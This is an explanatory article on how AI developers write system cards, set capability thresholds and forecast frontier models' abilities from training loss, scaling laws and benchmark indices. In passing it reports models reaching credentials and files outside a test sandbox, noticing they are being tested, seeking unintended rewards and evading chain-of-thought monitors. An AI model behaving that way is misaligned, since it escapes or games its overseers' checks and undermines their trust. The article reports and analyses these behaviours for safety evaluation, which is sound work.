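# How AI developers forecast and report a frontier model's capabilities before release

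## What a system card is and what kinds of claim it makes

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the tests it ran, the risks it looked for and the safeguards it added. OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and Google (which makes Gemini) all publish them with their frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time). Few outsiders can test a model before its release, so on launch day the card is often the main public evidence of what the model can do and how dangerous it might be.

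Developers don't all use the name "system card". Google calls its version a model card. xAI, the maker of the Grok models, uses both names in one document, which is titled *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) but is called "this model card" in its introduction.

### From a page or two to 217 pages

The practice began with *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019), which proposed that developers attach a standard record to each machine-learning model, so that people choosing between models could compare them on ethics and inclusion as well as the usual performance scores. A later review of the format, *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), lists its nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (such as the groups of people for whom results may differ), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

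*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes the proposal's two sample cards, one for a model that detects smiles and one for a model that detects toxic language. Each model did a single narrow job, and cards were meant to be only a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021). That paper also repeats a warning from Mitchell and colleagues that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. The warning still applies because developers still write the cards.

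The term "system card" is a little newer. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), by NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications policy, cites a February 2022 post in which Meta argued that a model rarely works alone. The same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, and a description of the classifier would not explain what either product does. OpenAI similarly argued to the agency that a system's effects also depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse.

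A system card can discuss a model's risks candidly and at length while disclosing little about the model itself. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023, covering the model's hazards and the steps the company had taken against them. But according to NTIA, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, hardware, training compute or dataset construction in the accompanying technical report.

By autumn 2026 Google had split the material between two documents. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in a newsletter, counts 14 pages in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon and 217 in a separate safety and security report. The card clearly derives from the 2019 format. It covers the kinds of training data, the hardware, the products that include the model, intended uses, known limitations, a knowledge cutoff of March 2026, benchmark scores and a summary of the safety results.

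The long report contains the detailed safety assessment. Google describes its safeguards in training and in use, then the tests under its safety framework, and adds three new assessments: how far AI has automated machine-learning research inside Google DeepMind, how great the risk is of losing control of its models, and how the models tend to behave when they could act against their developer's intentions. Mowshowitz welcomed the format but found the report frustrating, because many scores came with no way to interpret them and, in his reading, Google switched between two older Gemini models as the point of comparison so that Argon always looked better.

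When critics complained that the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was thin, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that a fuller report would come "once per model family". For Gemini 3 Pro, Google later published both a model card and a separate safety report.

### What the developer can know at each stage

Developers first pretrain a model, adjusting its internal numbers until it gets good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The main measurement at this stage is the loss, the model's average error on text it did not see in training. The loss falls as prediction improves, but it doesn't directly measure whether the finished model will be able to, for example, break into a web server.

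The next stage is post-training, in which the developer trains the model further on examples of good answers and uses reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well on some measure. The model can now follow instructions and use tools, so tests of its practical ability become informative. But the model is still changing. Developers save versions of it, called checkpoints, during training, and a test result describes the checkpoint that was tested. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 under the name "Model 3 Early". According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's findings are good evidence about a model closely related to the released one, and readers need to know that to interpret them properly.

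Staff often start using a model well before the public hears of it. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a set of third-party notes on an earlier Anthropic model, dates the start of internal use to February 24, 2026, six weeks before the card came out on April 7. Internal use gives the developer a record of the model doing real work, which no benchmark can provide. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation to compare GPT-6 Astra with its Sol model, and Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. However, employees mostly aren't trying to build weapons or commit crimes, so their use of a model is weak evidence about misuse. The model could also cause harm inside the company from the first day of internal use, before a card exists.

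Formal pre-release evaluation overlaps with all this. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an industry body that the large developers support, separates two sorts of test by their timing:

- Maximal capability evaluations run after the model has learned to follow instructions but before the developer adds guardrails. Testers use every tool they have, including further fine-tuning, to find the most the model can do.
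- Safeguard evaluations run after the guardrails are in place, to see what a user could still get out of the model. Developers should repeat them whenever the model, its training data or its tools change.

Some developers also run uplift studies, in which one group of people works on a risky task with the model and another works without it, perhaps with only web search. The difference in performance between the groups is an estimate of how much the model helps.

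Test results also depend on the model's settings. For its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran capability tests at maximum reasoning effort to get what it calls an upper bound. It ran everyday safety tests, such as those on mental health, at the lowest effort settings because most people use the model that way. The term "upper bound" overstates the capability result, because someone else may get more out of the model than these testers did with their methods.

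After the tests, the developer makes a determination, its formal decision on whether the model has reached a capability threshold. This can change as evidence comes in. OpenAI first said that Astra might reach its top level for cybersecurity, then ran more evaluations and announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached it.

Release gives developers evidence they lacked before, from the public's use of the model and attackers' attempts on it. Developers usually publish the card at about this point and continue to correct it afterward. One day after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark in September 2026 because it had set up the original test incorrectly. Anyone who cites a card should note which version they read.

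### Safety frameworks and their levels

A reader can only understand a determination by referring to the developer's safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic released the first version of its policy in September 2023. Its reasoning is that some risks do not exist when a company writes its rules but could emerge quickly, so the company should include in those rules what will happen if they do.

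OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* of July 2025, High in biology means that a model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI's Astra post explains in plain language that Critical in cybersecurity means a suitably equipped model can find previously unknown security holes and develop attacks that use them against a wide range of strongly defended systems, without step-by-step human direction. A model at that level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. In its newest determinations, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Only GPT-6.2 Astra is High in AI self-improvement, and it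 is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company.

Anthropic's chemical and biological threshold CB-1 concerns help with known weapons, and the higher threshold, CB-2, concerns help with novel ones. For AI research, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has two tests: whether a model could fully automate the company's research and development, and whether using it doubles the pace of the company's progress. The exact wording changes quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, the fifth version in under five months, and Anthropic had revised the threshold for novel weapons in May. "Below CB-2" may therefore not mean quite the same thing in a card from April as in one from November.

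Google's central term is the critical capability level (CCL), which Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines as a level at which a model could pose severe risk if the developer added no further mitigations. A model at Cyber Uplift Level 1, for example, could give significant help to people planning high-impact cyberattacks. Version 3.1, of April 17, 2026, added lower levels called tracked capability levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these trigger a proportionate assessment and response once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches a CCL.

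These scales can't be converted into one another. OpenAI's High level in biology depends on what a novice could do, while one of Anthropic's research thresholds depends on how fast Anthropic is progressing. The same model could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's.

### Five kinds of statement

System cards mix several kinds of statement, often within a paragraph, and each kind needs different evidence. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an essay on a personal site, sensibly proposes judging a card by whether an outside reader can follow the path from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards, and then to the remaining risk. To do that, the reader first has to tell the kinds of statement apart.

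Measurements are the easiest claims to recognise. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them. The figure for Mythos 5 was 39%. To judge such a number, a reader needs the test design, the checkpoint, the elicitation effort and the margin of error. Most of these scenarios could be solved only by escaping the sandbox, so 3.1% should not be read as the rate for ordinary work.

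A determination is a judgement based on measurements. In one exercise for Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted biology work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Even if readers can check the tests, they cannot check the conclusion unless the developer wrote down a threshold and a decision rule before seeing the scores.

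System cards also admit uncertainty. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security. An admission like this is useful if the developer also says which results it affects and by how much. Uncertainty may also lead a developer to take precautions. In July 2025 OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent met its High threshold in biology, but treated it as High as a precaution. That classification is not a finding that the model was dangerous. Google similarly said it "cannot rule out" Argon approaching certain levels.

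Descriptions of safeguards mostly show a developer's effort, though they can be mistaken for evidence of safety. Fable 5.2 has classifiers that block high-risk cybersecurity requests and most biology research, and Anthropic sends the blocked requests to an older model. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers the safeguards just as robust. The drop in blocks can't establish that they are, because it could reflect fewer false alarms or more missed attacks. Determining which would require results from people trying to get past the safeguards.

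In a forecast, the developer commits to a claim before there is anything to measure. The best evidence for a new forecast is a dated record of the developer's earlier forecasts and how they turned out. Anthropic's S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, contains a recent example of a forecast made outside a system card. In it, Anthropic said it had met its AI research threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

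Mowshowitz notes that the filing came one day after the release of Mythos 5.2, and that Anthropic had said in the card that use of the model did not double its pace of progress. He objects that the measurements could not support such a confident statement, because the central estimate was 1.88 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. The objection has force, though an estimate of overall pace does not show how much the model contributed, since progress can also speed up for other reasons. But Anthropic's policy applies when the company can "observe or expect" the specified acceleration, so the forecast was enough to cross the threshold regardless of the measurement.

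## Forecasting capabilities from training loss

A developer can forecast a frontier model's loss quite accurately before training it. It's much harder to forecast what a model with that loss will be able to do, and most arguments about using loss as a warning sign concern this difficulty.

### Loss and the scaling law

At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next. The loss is 0.11 if that probability was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Researchers average the loss over many tokens of held-out text, because a model could do well on its training data by memorising it.

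Cross-entropy loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between two equally likely tokens.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase a model's size, its data and its training compute (the total amount of calculation in training). A common form of the curve for compute is:

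L(C) = a·C^(-b) + c

C is the training compute and L(C) is the resulting loss. The constant c is a floor on the loss, which exists because some of what people write is unpredictable and even a perfect predictor would make errors. The constant a sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and b sets how fast the gap closes as compute grows.

In the invented example L = 1 + 2·C^(-0.1), the loss is 3.0 at C = 1, 2.26 with 100 times as much compute, and 1.80 with 10,000 times as much. Each hundredfold increase removes about 37% of the remaining distance to the floor of 1, so the loss falls smoothly, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute. A developer doesn't know the constants in advance, so it trains a series of small models with different amounts of compute, finds the values of a, b and c that best fit their losses, and extends the curve to the size of the run it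 is planning.

The floor is the hardest constant to estimate because small models' losses are still far above it. Suppose the developer in the example had only the runs at C = 1 and C = 100 and assumed a floor of zero. The fitted curve would predict a loss of 1.71 at C = 10,000, close to the true 1.80. At C = 100 million it would predict 0.97, which is impossible because the true floor is 1.

The forecast also assumes that the developer trains the large model the same way as the small ones. If the developer adopts better data or a better architecture after the small runs, it needs to do new ones because the old curve no longer applies.

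### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

The best-known public forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained small models with the same methods as GPT-4 but at most one ten-thousandth of the compute, and measured their loss on its internal codebase, which it had kept out of the training data. It then fitted the curve above, including the floor, to those losses. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after training began, without using partial results from that run, and the actual loss matched the prediction almost exactly. Outsiders couldn't reproduce the fit because OpenAI didn't publish the constants or the amount of compute.

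OpenAI also tried to predict an ability. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. OpenAI found that this relationship held approximately, using models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(-k)

E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. If a model solves each problem in the group half of the time, the left side is 0.69. If extra compute halves that number, the pass rate rises to 71%, and another halving raises it to 84%.

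OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. It registered its predictions before GPT-4's training ended. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, OpenAI could only use problems that every small model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts. The formula can therefore forecast performance on a task only if small models sometimes succeed at it. This restriction matters a great deal for safety, because small models likely never succeed at the most dangerous tasks in a safety framework.

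The report also includes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend reversed. The model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, even when the outcome went the other way. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse, apparently because they judged the decision by its outcome. Extending that trend would have meant predicting an even worse result for GPT-4, but it got nearly everything right.

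Meta published a more detailed forecast in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and it did so in two steps:

1. Meta trained small models with between 6×10^18 and 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOPs, the usual unit of training compute). It measured the loss of each one on the correct answers to benchmark questions and fitted a line relating that loss to compute.
2. It then fitted an S-shaped curve relating the loss on correct answers to accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. For this it added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute and covered the higher part of the curve.

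Meta chained the two together to predict its largest model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The model was trained with 3.8×10^25 FLOPs, about 3,800 times the compute of the largest of the small runs, and the forecast was only slightly too low.

Both forecasts are now outdated because they relate scores to pretraining compute and have no term for the long reinforcement learning that later models go through. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs, and that it hoped this would become a common goal in the field. Its system cards for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 report test results without such predictions, and no later card from a leading developer appears to contain any.

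Developers probably still make these forecasts in private. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and mentions that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is now Anthropic's chief science officer, so he is in a position to know. But outsiders have no record of how often private forecasts come true.

### Why abilities can jump when loss does not

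Loss is an average over single tokens, while most useful or dangerous tasks require many correct steps in a row. Suppose a task has 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish the task in 12% of attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 36% of the time, and at 99% it finishes 82% of the time. A rise of nine percentage points in accuracy per step therefore takes the model from usually failing to usually succeeding.

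Improvement is very hard to detect lower on the same curve. At 80% per step, the model finishes about 1% of the time, so a developer that ran 50 attempts would most likely see no successes. Those results would not distinguish the model from a much weaker one.

Real tasks are more complicated. Their steps aren't equally hard, and a model that notices its mistakes can fix them, which makes long tasks easier than the multiplication suggests. An obstacle the model can't get past makes them harder. Still, the arithmetic shows how a smooth curve and a sudden new ability can both accurately describe the same model.

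### The dispute over emergent abilities

Jason Wei and colleagues made these jumps in ability famous in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. In one example, GPT-3 models' accuracy on three-digit addition and similar arithmetic stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They collected dozens of such cases across several model families.

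Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo disagreed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), arguing that the jump usually comes from how researchers score the test. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a sum with one wrong digit. When they gave partial credit based on how many digits the model got wrong, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with size. When they kept exact matching but used many more test questions, small models scored above zero. In a large collection of tests, they found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing or close to it. They also made "emergent" abilities appear in image models by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

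All-or-nothing scoring is a convincing explanation for many of the graphs that show abilities appearing suddenly, but this is less reassuring for forecasting, because people often care about the all-or-nothing result. A program that is 95% correct may not run, and an attacker needs an exploit that works. To predict that result from a smoother measure, a forecaster has to know in advance which smaller steps make up the ability and how success on them combines, which is easy for addition but hard for finding security holes.

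Some evidence also suggests that changing the scoring doesn't remove every threshold. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same data and found that models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. But on several benchmarks, scores stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a certain value, and this remained true with smoother metrics. The finding supports loss as a better measure than size or compute, though developers can't use it to predict where the threshold for an untested ability will be.

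### Predicting benchmark scores and gains from reinforcement learning

Multiple-choice scores are harder to predict from loss because they also depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. A model scores a point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any wrong one. Two models can therefore give the correct option the same probability, and one can still lose the point because it gives one wrong option a higher probability. Loss on the correct answers doesn't measure how probability is divided among the wrong ones, and each step from loss to a final score weakens the statistical link between the two.

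Some researchers have since tried to fit accuracy directly to training compute, without predicting loss first. In tests on models of up to 17 billion parameters, this works well enough to be useful in planning. Frontier models are much larger, and researchers can fit such curves mostly for standard benchmarks on which small models already have some success.

How closely a benchmark resembles the model's training data also matters. *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution* (2026) compares pretraining data with common benchmarks using only word frequencies. Models tended to score higher when their training data matched the benchmark more closely, and among datasets that matched about equally well, the larger ones gave better results. A forecast may therefore succeed on such benchmarks partly because they resemble the training data, and that success would be a poor guide to how well it predicts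 performance on tasks unlike anything in the training data.

Forecasting the gains from reinforcement learning requires a different curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Devvrit Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour) to test whether these gains are predictable. They fitted an S-shaped curve, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off at a ceiling. With a stable training method, they could use smaller runs to predict the results of a run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours well. Some changes to the method affected only how fast the model reached the ceiling, while others changed the ceiling.

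So a developer can also forecast some results of post-training, at least the model's performance on new problems like those it is trained on. Predicting what the model will do on other tasks would be a further step, and most of a safety framework's thresholds concern those tasks.

### OpenAI's published figures

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the loss of its models from GPT-3.5 onward, which developers usually treat as a trade secret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a "compressor" on a very large amount of data. Compression is equivalent to prediction here because a program that predicts a text well can store it in less space. Pachocki wants developers to use loss to compare models and set safety standards.

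OpenAI takes its measurements on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it holds out of training, as the Hindustan Times reports. This continues the practice from GPT-4, whose loss forecast also concerned the company's codebase. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the abilities that Pachocki links to each level:

| Log-perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | fluent conversation |
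| about 0.91 | GPT-4 | productive chain-of-thought reasoning (working through a problem in writing before answering) |
| below 0.8 | recent models | "transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| about 0.76 | a recent model | answers to long-standing open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | none yet | unknown |

The differences look small, but each is an average over a great many tokens. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, then GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and the model with a loss of 0.76 about 47%. In the window Pachocki is watching, the probability would be about 50%.

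The most striking example comes from mathematics, where OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year with limited success. After it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki thinks deep-learning research could follow the same pattern, with AI finding a series of simple improvements to pretraining that people have overlooked, "as soon as 2027". This is a single case, though, and a new model usually brings changes to post-training along with a lower loss, so the lower loss may not explain all of the improvement.

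Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. OpenAI expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, and may not be testing for them. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, says that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which points on the scale.

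The statement about the next window is a very weak capability forecast. It doesn't specify an ability or a test, so almost any impressive result would count as confirming it. It is still useful as a warning because it includes a number that OpenAI can track, and OpenAI is not far from the window. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the exchange between the two companies, puts GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.761 and an unreleased OpenAI model from November at 0.732. Another improvement of the same size would bring OpenAI to 0.703.

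### How well loss tracks ability

Mint's *Explained* quotes Pachocki himself listing four weaknesses of loss as a measure. Developers use different test and training data. Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out progress made after pretraining. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach, so as models approach it, ever smaller improvements in loss may go with ever larger gains in intelligence.

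The omission of post-training is the most serious of these, and Anthropic quantified it in its reply on December 4. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and compared both companies' losses with the models' scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The figures below come from 机器之心's report.

| Model | Loss on its developer's own scale | AECI |
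|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The loss hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, while the score rose by 22 points. OpenAI had trained the later models to reason at length before answering, and the loss doesn't reflect this training. GPT-4.5 scored clearly worse than o3 despite a clearly better loss, so ranking OpenAI's models by loss would have misidentified the most capable one.

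Anthropic's newest figures include a smaller reversal, in which the model with the lower loss also had the lower AECI score. One of its unreleased models, from August 2026, had a loss of 0.238 and scored 175.8, while Opus 5.5 had a loss of 0.243 and scored 177.4. The difference in scores is small and could be due to noise or a difference in post-training.

The relationship between loss and capabilities isn't steady over longer periods. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time must have come from post-training and reasoning. Pretraining then began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3. According to 机器之心, an analysis by METR found the opposite mismatch in 2026. OpenAI's loss was falling about 4 to 10 times faster than before, but its ECI scores weren't rising nearly that much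 faster.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, a post by Ivanov from November 30, 2026, is the best attempt to measure how much of a model's capability is not reflected in its loss. Ivanov used open-weight models, which anyone can download, so he could measure each one's loss himself. His sample was 19 reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and the loss of the underlying pretrained model. The date term shows how much models improve over time when loss stays the same.

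That came to 6.9 points a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models overall were improving by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with an interval from 35% to 75%, so about half of the progress in these models would have happened even if pretraining had not improved.

Ivanov doubts how well this transfers to closed frontier models, and the doubt is reasonable. Nineteen models is a small sample, and loss and release date tend to move together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Makers of open models can also train on the outputs of stronger closed models, a source of improvement that the leading company doesn't have. But a rough estimate of half fits the rest of the evidence, in which loss explains a large part of ability but far from all of it.

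Differences between tokenizers are an easier problem to solve. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and different tokenizers cut the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one tokenizer cuts the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token will be 1.0 and 1.25. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz passes on a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If they don't, the change could explain some of the flat stretch in the curve.

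Researchers can compare the losses of different models by dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters or bytes instead of tokens, as long as they use the same text for every model. Ivanov made a correction of this kind.

Anthropic and OpenAI currently measure their models on different text and in different units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's run from 0.99 to 0.761, but Anthropic's lower figures don't mean that Claude predicts better. Microsoft's head of AI objected to OpenAI's proposal for the same reason, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

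A common test set would settle the units, but someone would still have to choose the text. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) criticises the habit of reporting perplexity on one undivided body of held-out data, since any such body mixes many kinds of language. Its benchmark measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains of English and code. OpenAI's main figure covers only OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which would make general progress look faster than it was. Ivanov's results are somewhat reassuring. He measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other data, all written after the models' training data ended, and his estimate hardly changed.

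Ord also worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out set is small. Random error could easily explain a gap as small as the 0.002 between o1 and o3, but it's much less likely to explain a fall from about 0.90 to 0.76 across several models tested on the same text. A bias that grows over time would be harder to rule out. For instance, later training data could include more code that resembles the snapshot, which would account for part of the fall in loss. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing margins of error and the same curve for other kinds of text.

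### The proposal for a shared limit

Pachocki wants developers to use loss to set limits as well as to describe progress. He proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone towards that is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects these monitors and other current auditing methods to become less effective as models improve, and models to become more aware of when they are being tested.

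Pachocki's proposal does not yet set a first limit or a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* cites a Reuters report that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports that no other developer had signed up when he published the proposal.

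Loss does have advantages for this purpose. A developer can measure it at the end of pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that might make a model dangerous, and it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do. It's also a better guide than compute, which existing laws use. California and New York both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 FLOPs. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than that to train, and many took far less. Better methods have cut the compute needed for a given ability so much that a threshold based on compute alone could miss some of the strongest models.

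But a measure that works well for research may fail when companies have a reason to manipulate it. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing Z, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, even though the model could be as capable as any other. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, use the same example and suspect that subtler versions exist. They would want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to check whether its developer had hidden some of its ability.

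Kaplan describes several of the subtler versions. A developer could change how it lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) at the end of training, or add a second training objective, and get a worse loss but an equally good model after reinforcement learning. This need not be deliberate cheating, since a company under a limit would stop trying to lower its loss. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so a poor figure does the company almost no harm. A poor score on a broad index of abilities does more harm, because the company must either sell a worse product or lie about its results.

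Larsen and colleagues, who work on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, warn that researchers would keep discovering better training methods while the limit stopped their companies from using them. If a company later broke the agreement, or everyone relaxed it, the accumulated improvements could produce a burst of rapid progress. They also think it plausible that post-training alone could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still favour the proposal, as long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would provide more time and developers could add further limits later.

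Ivanov's figure gives an idea of how much time. If the open-model results carried over, freezing loss would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown may be even smaller, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else.

Kaplan worries most about that shift in effort. He expects companies under a cap to apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller pretrained models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and a mistake in one can teach the model to seek rewards in ways its developer didn't want. As evidence that stronger pretraining may be safer, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. On Anthropic's automated misalignment audit, where lower is better, Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored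 2.79 and Fable 5.2 scored 2.67.

This support is weak because it comes from only four models from one company, and Kaplan acknowledges that Fable 5.2's high awareness of being in a test complicates the comparison. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he also concedes, in support of OpenAI's position, that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a monitor to read. He responds that developers can strengthen the monitoring models at the same pace.

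Kaplan would keep using loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model: a broad index such as ECI, tests of whether the model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also give outside evaluators access similar to employees', including to unreleased models, and require developers to wait for a set period before using a new model to build its successor.

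## Forecasting from earlier models and trends

The simplest way to forecast a new model's scores is to fit a line to the scores of the last several models and extend it. These scores come from finished models, so they include the effects of post-training, which a forecast from loss leaves out. But a trend line fails when the rate of progress changes, which is when a warning would be most useful.

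### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is a poor basis for a long trend. Early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%, so it shows progress only in between. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who sat different papers.

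The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty, both on the same scale. A common form of the equation is:

score = σ(s·(ability − difficulty))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant s sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce all the known scores at once. The models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, as long as there is enough overlap between the benchmarks they take.

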